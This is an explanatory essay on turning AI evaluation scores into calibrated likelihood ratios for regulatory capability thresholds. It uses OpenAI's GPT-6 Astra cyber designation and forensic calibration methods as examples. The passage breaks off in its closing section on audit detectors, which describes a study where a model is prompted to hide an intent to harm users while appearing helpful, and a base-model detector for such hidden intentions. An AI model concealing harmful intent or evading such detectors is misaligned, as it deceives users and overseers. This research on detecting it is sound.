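# Turning AI evaluation scores into calibrated evidence for regulatory threshold decisions

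## What a score must be converted into before a regulator can act on it

An AI evaluation is a test in which a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher gives a model tasks, or attacks its safeguards, and records what happens. The raw result is a score, such as the share of tasks the model completed, its failure rate or the output of a detector. Developers' obligations increasingly depend on these results. If a model can do certain dangerous things, its developer may have to guard its weights more closely, restrict who may use it or hold back its release. A threshold decision is a choice to impose, lift or withhold such an obligation based on whether a model exceeds a set level of capability or risk.

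A pass rate of 80% describes one model's results on one set of tasks. To decide whether the model exceeds a regulatory threshold, a regulator also needs to know how probable it is that the model does, and how bad a wrong decision would be in either direction. To use the score in that decision, the regulator must first convert it into a likelihood ratio, which doctors and forensic scientists have more practice using than AI regulators do.

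### The designation of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a threshold decision over GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. The company's Preparedness Framework, a policy from December 2023, sorts models by dangerous capability, and in cybersecurity the level above High is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws nobody knew of) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

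After expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had not yet classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met it, the first of its models to do so.

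OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, repeats the designation, and the card's change log up to 29 September records no revision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, addresses the same question for the next version in a section on the evaluations that inform the assessment of Critical cyber capabilities.

The August and September statements are far apart as claims about probability, and both are vague. "Cannot rule out" fits any probability above the small figure that would count as ruling something out, perhaps 1% or 10%. "We now believe" suggests a probability above 50% and could mean near-certainty. OpenAI didn't give a probability, a prior or a likelihood ratio in either post.

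It did describe its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on which a model must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second set from 20 high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been disclosed more recently. On this set Astra ran code of its choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it built one chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

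These results differ considerably in weight as evidence. A model well short of Critical could plausibly get 100% on ExploitBench, because the benchmark starts from flaws that others have already found, and finding them is half of the first condition. A browser chain that starts from undiscovered flaws is much closer to the condition, but the condition requires many critical systems, and OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. The wording of the threshold also affects the weight, because a result can be strong evidence that a model has one ability or the other and weak evidence that it has both. *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, presents the two abilities as if a model needed both, but OpenAI's text uses "either".

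### Kinds of threshold decision

OpenAI was applying its own rule to its own model. In the EU, the law sets part of the threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its provider takes on further duties.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, gives providers one way of meeting those duties, and it bases the decision on capability rather than computing power. For each risk it has identified, a provider normally defines systemic risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though they may also take in propensities and risk estimates, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider then determines whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for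 capability gains after the test, evaluations that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and users getting round safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add mitigations and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. Measure 4.1 requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, and Measure 3.4 allows a provider to express its risk estimate as a single word such as "moderate".

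The people who chaired the drafting expected these duties to fall on about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models may exceed the compute threshold within a few years, at which point exceeding it would no longer distinguish the most advanced models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three kinds of threshold that these regimes mix. A compute threshold is easy to check but a very imperfect proxy for risk, so the paper proposes using it as a first filter. A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "Critical", marks a level of ability beyond which a model needs extra safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. It might require that an AI system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given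 number of percentage points. Older industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use. Estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company that has to keep its estimate below a limit has a reason to produce a low one. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. OpenAI's decision two years later was still roughly consistent with this approach. The designation depended on what Astra can do, and the company dealt with the harm Astra might cause separately, when it chose the safeguards.

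This distinction determines how many inferences are needed to get from a score to a threshold decision. A test of exploit-writing provides direct evidence about the ability to write exploits. Using the same test to judge whether a risk threshold has been crossed also requires estimates of who would attack, how often, how successfully, and how many attacks the safeguards would stop.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

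The likelihood ratio of a score is the probability of that score if the model is above the threshold, divided by the probability of that score if the model is below it. For example, if 60% of models above the threshold reach a certain mark on a test and 6% of models below the threshold do, the likelihood ratio for a model that reaches the mark is 10.

Only the likelihood ratio counts, which is how often the evidence turns up in harmful acts relative to benign ones. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) compares two kinds of evidence. The first turns up in 1 of 100 harmful acts and 1 of 1,000 benign ones, so its ratio is 10. The second turns up in 1 of 5 harmful acts and 4 of 5 benign ones, so its ratio is 0.25. The second is twenty times as common as the first among harmful acts, but it points towards innocence because it is even more common among benign acts.

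The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Prior odds are the odds before anyone takes the score into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of "above" given the score as

P(above | score) = P(score | above) × P(above) / P(score),

and the probability of "below" has the same form. Divide the first by the second and P(score) cancels, which leaves

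posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

OpenAI's two statements therefore reveal little about how strong its evidence was. If "we now believe" means a probability above 50%, a company that started from a prior of 5% needs a likelihood ratio above 19. From a prior of 1% it needs a ratio above 99, and from 30% a ratio of 2.4 is enough. The August statement is even less specific. If "ruled out" means a probability under 1%, a company that started from 5% can rule the level out only if its results are more than five times as probable from a model below the threshold as from one above it. A test that revealed nothing, with a ratio of 1, would not rule the level out. By its own account OpenAI had more evidence than that, since it reported significant advances over earlier models, but the August statement doesn't convey how much more.

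### When the odds justify action

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to impose an obligation. If it acts and the model is in fact below the threshold, society bears the cost of a false alarm, F. If it holds off and the model is above, society bears the cost of a miss, M. Let p be the posterior probability that the model is above. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of holding off is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when

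p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the posterior odds. So the rule is to act when the posterior odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Substituting Bayes' rule and rearranging gives the bar that the evidence has to clear:

likelihood ratio > [P(below) / P(above)] × [F / M].

Kaplow derives this rule for legal decisions that govern future conduct, such as licensing nuclear plants, approving drugs and clearing mergers. He writes Loss for the false-alarm cost and Gain for what a correct prohibition saves. He also shows that the usual standards of proof are likelihood-ratio tests with a fixed multiplier in place of these costs. The multiplier is 1 under the preponderance rule, which requires only that liability be more likely than not. It is 3 if "clear and convincing" evidence means a probability above 75%, and 9 if "beyond a reasonable doubt" means above 90%.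 These multipliers don't change with the stakes of the particular case, so Kaplow hopes, and presumes, that regulatory agencies do not follow the preponderance rule.

Both kinds of error could do harm in the case of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will also block some agencies and businesses from legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. If the limits are too loose, attackers could use the model to search continuously for unknown flaws, or the model itself could act without authorization.

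Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that a model is above the threshold is 5%, so the odds against are 19 to 1, and that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The regulator should then act if the posterior probability exceeds 20%, which requires a score with a likelihood ratio above 19 × 1/4, or 4.75. A ratio of 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so the regulator should impose the obligation even though the model is probably below the threshold. A ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%, so the regulator should hold off.

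The bar moves a long way with the inputs:

| Prior probability that the model is above | Miss as costly as a false alarm | Miss 4 times as costly | Miss 20 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 24.75 | 4.95 |
| 5% | 19 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each cell gives the likelihood ratio above which acting is better than not acting. Where that ratio is less than 1, the regulator should act without any test, and should still act if a test gives weak evidence against acting. In Kaplow's example, a doctor should give a life-saving treatment with modest side effects after an uninformative test, even though the patient is probably healthy.

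F and M depend on the action, so the same evidence can justify one step but not another. This is a reasonable interpretation of what OpenAI did on 7 August. At "cannot rule out" it already isolated test environments, monitored every agentic use of Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls. These steps have drawbacks, but a company can reverse them within weeks, so F is low and the bar is too. The bar also depends on how well the obligation works. If the safeguards would avert only half of M, the harm of a miss, the bar in the worked example doubles to 9.5, and the ratio of 10 barely exceeds it.

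Two of Kaplow's complications apply to AI. First, the formula fits decisions that affect only future conduct. When a rule also influences what people do beforehand, the best bar is different and the prior is no longer central. Drug approval has both effects, since it influences which drugs companies develop as well as which ones they sell. A capability threshold surely has both too, because a developer that knows the threshold can train and test with it in mind. Second, a regulator can often ask for more evidence before deciding. In proceedings with several stages, the critical ratio depends on the evidence already received, so it is no longer a fixed number. OpenAI similarly used the weeks between its two statements to gather more evidence and run additional evaluations.

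### Who should supply the prior, the costs and the ratio

The likelihood ratio is a technical matter, so whoever ran the test is best placed to state it, with evidence for both the numerator and the denominator. Weighing a false alarm against a miss means deciding how much delayed defensive work is worth one averted attack. That is a question about public values, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to say how much risk is acceptable. A developer's view of the trade-off is also skewed, because it loses sales from a false alarm while the damage from a miss falls largely on other people.

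The prior is harder to assign. A regulator could base it on information such as training compute, the record of comparable models and the recent pace of progress, but has to leave out the test result so that the same score doesn't count twice. The regulator ought to publish the prior, since people will disagree about it and it can change the decision. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, for example, a likelihood ratio of 3 justifies action at a prior of 20% but not at 5%.

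Suppose a developer skips all this and reports a 34% chance that its model is above the threshold. That figure could come from a prior of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 10, from a prior of 34% and a test that revealed nothing, or from a prior of 60% and a result that counted in the model's favour. A regulator who finds the developer's prior too low cannot substitute a better one without knowing the likelihood ratio. If the developer compares the 34% with its own undisclosed cutoff and announces only that the model falls below the threshold, outsiders also cannot see how it weighed the two possible errors. A cutoff of 50%, for example, treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. OpenAI's "we now believe" is a verdict of this type, without even the percentage. That verdict was a cautious one, but a company could use the same wording to clear a model.

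A published ratio would be an improvement only if it were trustworthy. To check that, the evaluator needs a reference population, which is the set of models, people or uses against which to interpret the score. Here it would consist of models already known to be above or below the threshold. The evaluator can use this set to check both discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score separates the two groups, whatever its units. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, and a stated ratio of 10 is calibrated if results with that label occur ten times as often among models above the threshold as among models below it. A test may have good discrimination and poor calibration. If an evaluator reports 10 when the correct ratio is 3, the test may still rank every model correctly, but the regulator in the worked example will act when it should have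 held off.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. Until then, the threshold had been theoretical, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The reference population therefore had no earlier Critical models from which to estimate how often such models score 100% on ExploitBench. It did include models below the threshold, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed at High. Astra far outperformed Sol, which is good evidence that Astra is the stronger model, but the comparison does not show how far above Sol the threshold lies.

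The ratio also depends on which below-threshold models are used for comparison. In the earlier example, 60% of models above the threshold pass the test and 6% of those below it do, a ratio of 10. But the 6% is an average over weak and strong models. Among models just below the threshold, the pass rate might be 40%, so if the question is whether a new model is just above or just below, the ratio falls to 1.5. Combining results raises a similar problem. An evaluator can multiply the ratios from several tests only if, among models on the same side of the threshold, doing well on one test doesn't make doing well on another more likely. ExploitBench and a second benchmark with the same design are very unlikely to meet that condition.

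Expert judgement can fill such gaps, and evidently did in OpenAI's decision, but a likelihood ratio based on judgement has no track record to check it against. Forensic laboratories are in a much better position because they fit their likelihood ratios to comparison scores from samples of known origin.

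## How forensic science turns comparison scores into likelihood ratios

Forensic examiners often have to judge whether two traces come from the same source. The traces might be a threatening phone call and a suspect's police interview, a smudged fingermark and a clean print from a known finger, or DNA from a crime scene and DNA from a known person. Software can compare the two and produce a score. This score, like a pass rate on an AI benchmark, is not yet a likelihood ratio.

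Many crime laboratories already report the strength of DNA evidence as a likelihood ratio (Hannig and Iyer, 2021, *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*). Researchers have developed or proposed similar methods for fingerprints, footwear, glass, drugs, handwriting and firearms. The procedure is easiest to follow in voice comparison, because researchers there have written down each step and criticised casework that left one out.

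### From two recordings to a labelled set of scores

The examiner begins with two hypotheses: that the same person is speaking on both recordings, and that the speakers are different people. The second hypothesis is incomplete until the examiner specifies the relevant population, the group of other people who might have been speaking, such as women who speak a particular language with a particular accent.

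A first statistical model then has to measure how similar the recorded voices are and how typical they are of the relevant population. If both voices are average for the region, a close resemblance is weak evidence, because many other people would resemble the suspect equally well.

The output of this model has the form of a log likelihood ratio, but examiners can seldom treat it as one. Morrison and Poh (2018), in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, give the example of a common type of voice model with 85,988 parameters, far more than anyone can estimate well from the recordings usually available. A higher output should still mean stronger evidence that the recordings are of the same speaker, but its size can't be interpreted. Examiners therefore use the output as a score and convert it into a likelihood ratio with a second, much simpler model. They call this step calibration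 and the result a score-based likelihood ratio.

To fit the second model, the examiner needs scores from pairs of recordings already known to come from the same speaker or from two different speakers. The examiner gets these scores by running the pairs through the first model, using only recordings that played no part in building it. In one real case, recordings of 61 speakers yielded 111 same-speaker scores and 9,720 different-speaker scores.

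The pairs also have to reproduce the conditions of the case. If the questioned recording is a mobile phone call and the known one is a police interview in an echoing room, each pair should contain one recording of each type. *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) describes a case in which the calibration data fell far short of this requirement. The speakers had West Yorkshire accents, and the questioned recordings were made covertly in a car, with engine and traffic noise. The calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern English accents. They included only one recording of each person, so the same-speaker pairs were different parts of the same recording, which presumably resemble each other much more than two separate calls do.

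### The equal-variance Gaussian model, with an AI example

The simplest conversion assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution and that both distributions have the same variance, σ². Let μs be the mean score of the same-source pairs and μd the mean score of the different-source pairs. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the observed score divided by the height of the second. In the logarithm of that ratio the squared terms cancel, because the variances are equal, and a straight line remains:

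ln LR = a + b × score, where b = (μs − μd) / σ² and a = −b × (μs + μd) / 2.

A score halfway between the two means gives a ratio of 1, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by the same factor. If the variances differed, the squared terms would not cancel, and beyond some point a higher score would lower the ratio.

The same arithmetic applies to AI models by analogy. Suppose an evaluator has run a benchmark on many models known to be above or below a capability threshold. Those above it average 60, those below it average 40, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. Then b is 20/100, or 0.2, and a is −0.2 × 50, or −10. A new model that scores 70 has a log likelihood ratio of −10 + 0.2 × 70 = 4, which is a likelihood ratio of about 55.

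Now suppose the new model had far more training compute than most of the below-threshold models in the set. If it is below the threshold, it is probably one of the stronger models in that group. If those stronger below-threshold models average 50, then b is 0.1, a is −5.5, and the same model with the same score of 70 has a log ratio of 1.5 and a likelihood ratio of about 4.5.

The difference is enough to reverse a decision. In the earlier illustration, with a prior of 5% and a miss counted as four times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio had to reach 4.75. A ratio of 55 is well above that and gives a posterior probability of about 74%, while 4.5 is just below it and gives about 19%.

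However, the regulator may have to raise the 5% prior after narrowing the population, because excluding weak models makes "above" more probable before anyone looks at the score. If the prior rises to 20%, the bar falls to 1, and a ratio of 4.5 is enough. The prior and the ratio have to use the same description of the alternative. If the prior takes account of the compute and the ratio does not, the regulator counts the model's advantage over weak models twice.

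### Logistic regression and the training prior

Real scores often don't form two normal curves of equal variance. Examiners therefore usually estimate a and b by logistic regression, which depends less on that assumption. They label each same-source score 1 and each different-source score 0, then fit the line that makes those labels most probable. When the scores are normal with equal variance and the sample is large, logistic regression gives the same a and b as the Gaussian formula.

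There is a trap in using it. Logistic regression normally estimates posterior odds, and these depend on how many examples of each kind the training set happened to contain. To get the likelihood ratio, the examiner has to remove the training prior:

ln LR = fitted log odds − ln(number of same-source examples / number of different-source examples).

Suppose an evaluator fits the regression to 10 models above the threshold and 90 below it, and the fitted probability of "above" at some score is 50%, which is odds of 1. The training prior odds were 1 to 9, so the score raised the odds ninefold, and its likelihood ratio is 9. An evaluator who didn't subtract the log of the training prior odds would report that the score was uninformative. With 90 models above and 10 below, the same mistake would overstate the evidence ninefold. Morrison and Poh avoid the subtraction by weighting the examples so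 that the two groups count equally, which makes the training prior odds 1.

### Shrinkage when the sample is small

With few examples, the fitted curves can be some distance from the true ones, and the error is worst in the tails, where the largest ratios come from. In an extreme case that Morrison and Poh reanalysed, the question was which of two sisters was speaking on a mobile phone recording. The sisters cooperated, and the examiners had five recordings of each, all made with the same phone. Morrison and Poh converted the measurement from the questioned recording in four ways:

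| Method | Likelihood ratio in favour of the younger sister |
|---|---|
| Equal-variance Gaussian | about 1,700,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Bayesian version with uninformative priors | 2,439 |
| Empirical lower and upper bounds | 5 |
| Regularized logistic regression | 4.6 |

All four figures point to the same sister. The first is absurd given only ten recordings, and Morrison and Poh think even the second may be hard to justify.

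The other methods use shrinkage, which pulls the ratio towards 1, more strongly when there are fewer data. The Bayesian version replaces the two normal curves with broader ones that allow for uncertainty about the true means and variance. The regularized regression flattens the fitted line by adding artificial data points that each carry both labels. Morrison and Poh gave these points the combined weight of five real observations, a choice they acknowledge is arbitrary.

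The method of empirical bounds caps the likelihood ratio. It assumes the set contains one more misleading result, and cuts off ratios so large that a single such result would leave the decision maker worse off than with no system. If the two groups don't overlap, the cap is the number of training examples in the less likely group, which is why the sisters case gives 5.

Shrinkage would also change the result in the AI example. Morrison and Poh ran a simulation 1,000 times with ten scores per group and group means two standard deviations apart, as in the AI example, where the means are 40 and 60 and the standard deviation is 10. The unshrunk Gaussian method often exaggerated the evidence considerably, while the regularized regression almost always gave a ratio nearer to 1 than the true one. If an evaluator had only ten models in each group, with the same means and spread, the Bayesian method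 would reduce the ratio from 55 to roughly 20, and the empirical cap could not be much above 10.

Shrinkage makes likelihood ratios somewhat less accurate when the data are good. It also tends to understate the strength of the evidence, whichever side it supports. That is generally desirable in a criminal court, where nobody wants someone convicted on an exaggerated number. A regulator has less reason to prefer it, because understating the evidence that a model is dangerous also does harm.

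### Validation and the log-likelihood-ratio cost

After fitting the conversion, the examiner tests it on cases that were not used to fit it. With limited data, this usually means cross-validation. To test a comparison involving one speaker, Morrison and Poh removed every score involving that speaker and refitted the conversion.

The standard measure of performance is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Each same-source pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/LR), and each different-source pair receives a penalty of log₂(1 + LR). Cllr is the average of the two groups' mean penalties. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, so a system with a higher Cllr is worse than none. The penalty is large when a ratio is confidently wrong. For example, a ratio of 100 receives a penalty of about 0.01 if the pair has the same source and about 6.7 if it doesn't.

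The cost has two components. To separate them, an analyst applies the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to the reported ratios. The algorithm adjusts their values to minimize the cost while keeping them in order. The reduction in cost is the calibration loss. The remaining cost is due to poor discrimination, because no relabelling of the scores could remove it.

In the AI example, suppose an evaluator fits the conversion to below-threshold models with a mean score of 40, then applies it to strong models with a mean score of 50. The cost is about 1.03, so on average the regulator would do slightly better to ignore the ratios. The correct conversion for the strong models would have a cost of about 0.85, which reflects how little the benchmark separates the two groups. The remaining cost, nearly 0.2, is calibration loss from using the wrong population.

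Hannig and Iyer found large calibration losses in published forensic systems that discriminate well. They checked whether each range of reported ratios appeared as often in same-source comparisons as it should have, given how often it appeared in different-source ones. One system compared paint from 36 cars and combined seven chemical measurements by multiplying their ratios. It gives a randomly chosen same-source comparison a higher ratio than a randomly chosen different-source one about 98% of the time. Yet when it reported a ratio of 12,000, it may have overstated the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. The proper ratio would then be between 12 and 0.12, and a ratio of 0.12 points slightly toward different sources. Part of the error may come from multiplying ratios for measurements that were not independent.

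A fingerprint system also discriminated very well, but it overstated the evidence for reported ratios from 1/100 to 10,000, the range with enough data to check. A system for comparing inks discriminated slightly less well than the paint system but was much better calibrated. A laboratory that chose between the paint and ink systems on discrimination alone would pick the one with worse calibration, which is the wrong one for reporting ratios.

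These tests can't show whether the data represent the case, and this limitation matters a great deal for AI. Examiners normally choose the validation data by the same criteria as the calibration data, and often split one collection into two. Morrison points out that if the collection doesn't represent the case, no amount of testing on it will reveal the mistake, and every measure of performance will be misleading. Someone has to judge which population to use before testing starts. Morrison recommends that examiners describe their data openly, so that another expert can review the choice and a court can hear arguments about it.

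Morrison also warns against computing the calibration loss for a system that an examiner has already calibrated properly. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm overfits the validation sample, so any calibration loss that appears to remain is mostly due to overfitting and sampling variation. Hannig and Iyer address the same problem by putting confidence intervals around their estimates of overstatement.

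### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

A linear conversion can only stretch and shift the scores. If the original distributions are skewed, the converted ones will be too, and the likelihood ratios may be far from perfectly calibrated. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2024) proposes a method that addresses this by first choosing what distributions the converted scores should have.

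Morrison takes his definition of perfect calibration from an older maxim, that "the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio". For example, a reported ratio of 10 should be 10 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. A system meets this condition exactly if its log likelihood ratios follow two normal curves with the same variance σ², one centred on +σ²/2 and the other on −σ²/2. The AI example has this form after conversion, with curves centred on +2 and −2 and a variance of 4.

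In the main versions of the method, the analyst first calibrates the labelled scores provisionally, for example with logistic regression, and calculates the log-likelihood-ratio cost. Each value of this cost corresponds to one perfectly calibrated pair of normal curves, which becomes the target. The analyst then sets the labels aside and maps each score to the log likelihood ratio at the same percentile of the two target curves combined. For example, a score at the 90th percentile of the training scores becomes the log likelihood ratio at the 90th percentile of the combined target. The same mapping converts the score from the case at hand.

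On simulated and real data, Morrison found that the method gave better calibration than logistic regression and a competitive log-likelihood-ratio cost. The conversion can curve to fit the scores, and a higher score never produces a lower ratio. It still depends on the labelled set, so with only a handful of AI models the percentiles would be very rough, and the target distribution would have the right shape but not necessarily the right width.

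### Putting the ratio into words

Courts may find a bare number hard to use, so forensic scientists sometimes translate it. The 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives the following scale as an example:

| Likelihood ratio | Verbal equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1 | No support for one proposition over the other |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
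| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support |
| More than 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support |

In the AI example, the score of 70 would give moderate support for "above the threshold" with one population and weak support with the other. A regulator shouldn't rely on such words alone, because how strong the evidence must be to justify action depends on the prior and the consequences of a wrong decision. Lund and Iyer (2017) note in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that verbal expressions also can't be multiplied by prior odds.

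### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have a deeper objection to the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the juror multiplies it by their own prior. Many forensic scientists defend this as the rational way to handle evidence. Lund and Iyer reply that Bayesian decision theory covers only how one person should update their own beliefs with their own likelihood ratio, and has no rule for using someone else's.

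The expert's likelihood ratio can differ from the juror's even if both reason perfectly. When the alternative hypothesis covers many possibilities, the denominator of the ratio is an average over them, weighted by how probable each one is if the main hypothesis is false. These weights are prior beliefs, and the expert doesn't know the juror's. The ratio in the AI example changed from 55 to 4.5 for the same reason. The expert and juror may also choose different statistical models for the same data, since a finite sample is generally consistent with many models.

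Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show how much a ratio depends on such choices. The analyst arranges the assumptions in a lattice, from permissive ones, such as "the distribution is continuous", to restrictive ones, such as "the distribution is normal with a known standard deviation". At each level, the analyst finds the range of likelihood ratios from models that meet the assumptions and fit the data by a stated test. These ranges form an uncertainty pyramid, which usually narrows as the assumptions get stronger. If the range is narrow even under weak assumptions, a decision maker can rely on the ratio without accepting all of the expert's assumptions.

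One demonstration simulated 10,000 fingers, with a clean print and a degraded mark from each. An existing algorithm scored 10,000 comparisons of prints and marks from the same finger and 100,000 comparisons from different fingers. A score of 20 was about ten times as frequent among matching pairs as among non-matching pairs, which suggests a likelihood ratio of about 10. The highest score for a non-matching pair was 36, so for scores of 37 and 38 the data set a lower limit on the likelihood ratio but no upper limit.

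Capability thresholds are likely to raise the same difficulty. A regulator will most want a ratio for a model that scores higher than every known below-threshold model, as GPT-6 Astra may well have done on some of OpenAI's tests. Even with 100,000 comparisons, an analyst could not determine how large the ratio is for scores above the highest one observed. Any exact figure there comes from the shape the analyst assumed for the tail of the distribution.

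Lund and Iyer describe an objection to their position from some Bayesians, who hold that it makes no sense to attach an uncertainty to a likelihood ratio because the calculation already accounts for all of the evaluator's uncertainty. That is a coherent view of a personal belief, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to adopt someone else's belief.

As a practical compromise, Morrison and Poh urge both sides to use methods with shrinkage, whatever they believe about the nature of probability. Analysts would still measure the imprecision, but only to decide whether a system is good enough for casework. Shrinkage guards against overconfidence from a small sample, but it doesn't resolve disagreement over the relevant population.

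Hannig and Iyer (Iyer also co-wrote the NIST critique) answer more directly that a juror can treat the expert's number as evidence in its own right. Suppose that, in cases where the truth is known, the system reports a likelihood ratio of 100 a hundred times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. If the juror accepts those cases as a fair guide to the present one, the juror's own likelihood ratio for that report is 100, the same as the expert's. Any disagreement is then about whether the test cases are relevant, which outsiders can at least examine.

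Lund and Iyer accept that the usual practice may be well founded for simple DNA samples, which have plenty of DNA from few people. In those cases, they would expect most people to agree after a thorough analysis of the assumptions. DNA evidence in general is less simple. Some software uses only the positions of the peaks in a DNA profile, while other software also uses their heights, and different experts sometimes reach quite different likelihood ratios.

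The objection is strong against a ratio reported alone, but it is less damaging to regulation than to a jury trial. Jurors cannot agree on a population and a statistical model before the trial, whereas a regulator can publish both before any developer submits an AI model and revise them for the next submission. The regulator can also require the evaluator to provide the labelled reference scores along with the ratio. Anyone who thinks the below-threshold average should be 50 instead of 40 can then quickly redo the calculation.

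### What an AI regulator would need

The first requirement is a set of models known to be above or below the threshold. A forensic laboratory can record a person twice and be certain that both recordings have the same source. Nobody can be equally certain that a model is above a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to many hardened systems. The nearest equivalent is probably to put existing models through a long and expensive expert assessment and treat the verdicts as the truth. The ratio would then express how strongly a score on a cheap benchmark supports the verdict the full assessment would give. The procedure would be circular if the experts had relied on the same benchmark.

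The second requirement is enough independent models in both groups. In voice comparison, ten speakers with two recordings each produce 100 scores, but Morrison and Poh base their corrections on the ten speakers because the scores reuse the same voices. Successive versions of one developer's model also share data and methods, so thirty models from six developers might provide little more information than six. Validation should therefore hold out all the models from one developer at a time.

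Under the rule of empirical bounds, a reported ratio of 55 would need roughly 55 independent models below the threshold, even if the two groups didn't overlap at all. If the number of independent models is close to the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the EU code's drafting had in mind, a cautious evaluator could report a ratio of perhaps 5 to 15 at most. That would clear the bar of 4.75 but fall far short of the 99 required at a prior of 1% with equal costs.

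If a threshold has no known models above it, as with Critical before Astra, no calibration method can supply the numerator of the likelihood ratio. An evaluator could fit the conversion at a lower threshold that some models have already passed, such as OpenAI's High level, and assume that the benchmark works similarly at higher levels, but the reference data wouldn't show whether that assumption was correct.

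The models also have to be tested under matching conditions. If older models had one attempt at each task and the new model has a hundred attempts, better tools and more tokens, the comparison is like one between a noisy covert recording and studio speech. Evaluators can fix this by rerunning the older models under the new conditions, as long as those models are still available. The relevant population will also keep changing, because next year's strongest below-threshold models will probably be stronger than this year's. Evaluators would therefore have to refit the conversion regularly, whereas a voice laboratory can expect a region's accents to change slowly.

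Some of these requirements are easier to meet when testing a single output or training run instead of a whole model. An audit detector, which looks for signs of one particular fault, can have hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, but its calibration may not hold for a different model.

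## Two audit detectors whose calibration did not carry over

Two studies from 2026 tested whether an auditor can treat a detector's numbers as evidence. Both detectors ranked cases well, but their numbers were often badly calibrated, and the size of the error changed with the model or the benchmark.

### A likelihood ratio from a base model

In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tried to identify which hidden instructions a model was following. In the main safety test, the Olmo 3 assistant model received a system prompt, which users don't normally see. The prompt told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and should therefore act helpfully and honestly. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram filtered out answers that hinted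 at the prompt, and the rest read like ordinary advice.

The detector uses Olmo's base model, the version that has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Amram computes the probability of an answer x to a question q twice, once after a header describing an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user (A) and once after a neutral header (B). The score is

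Λ(x) = ln P(x | header A, q) − ln P(x | header B, q).

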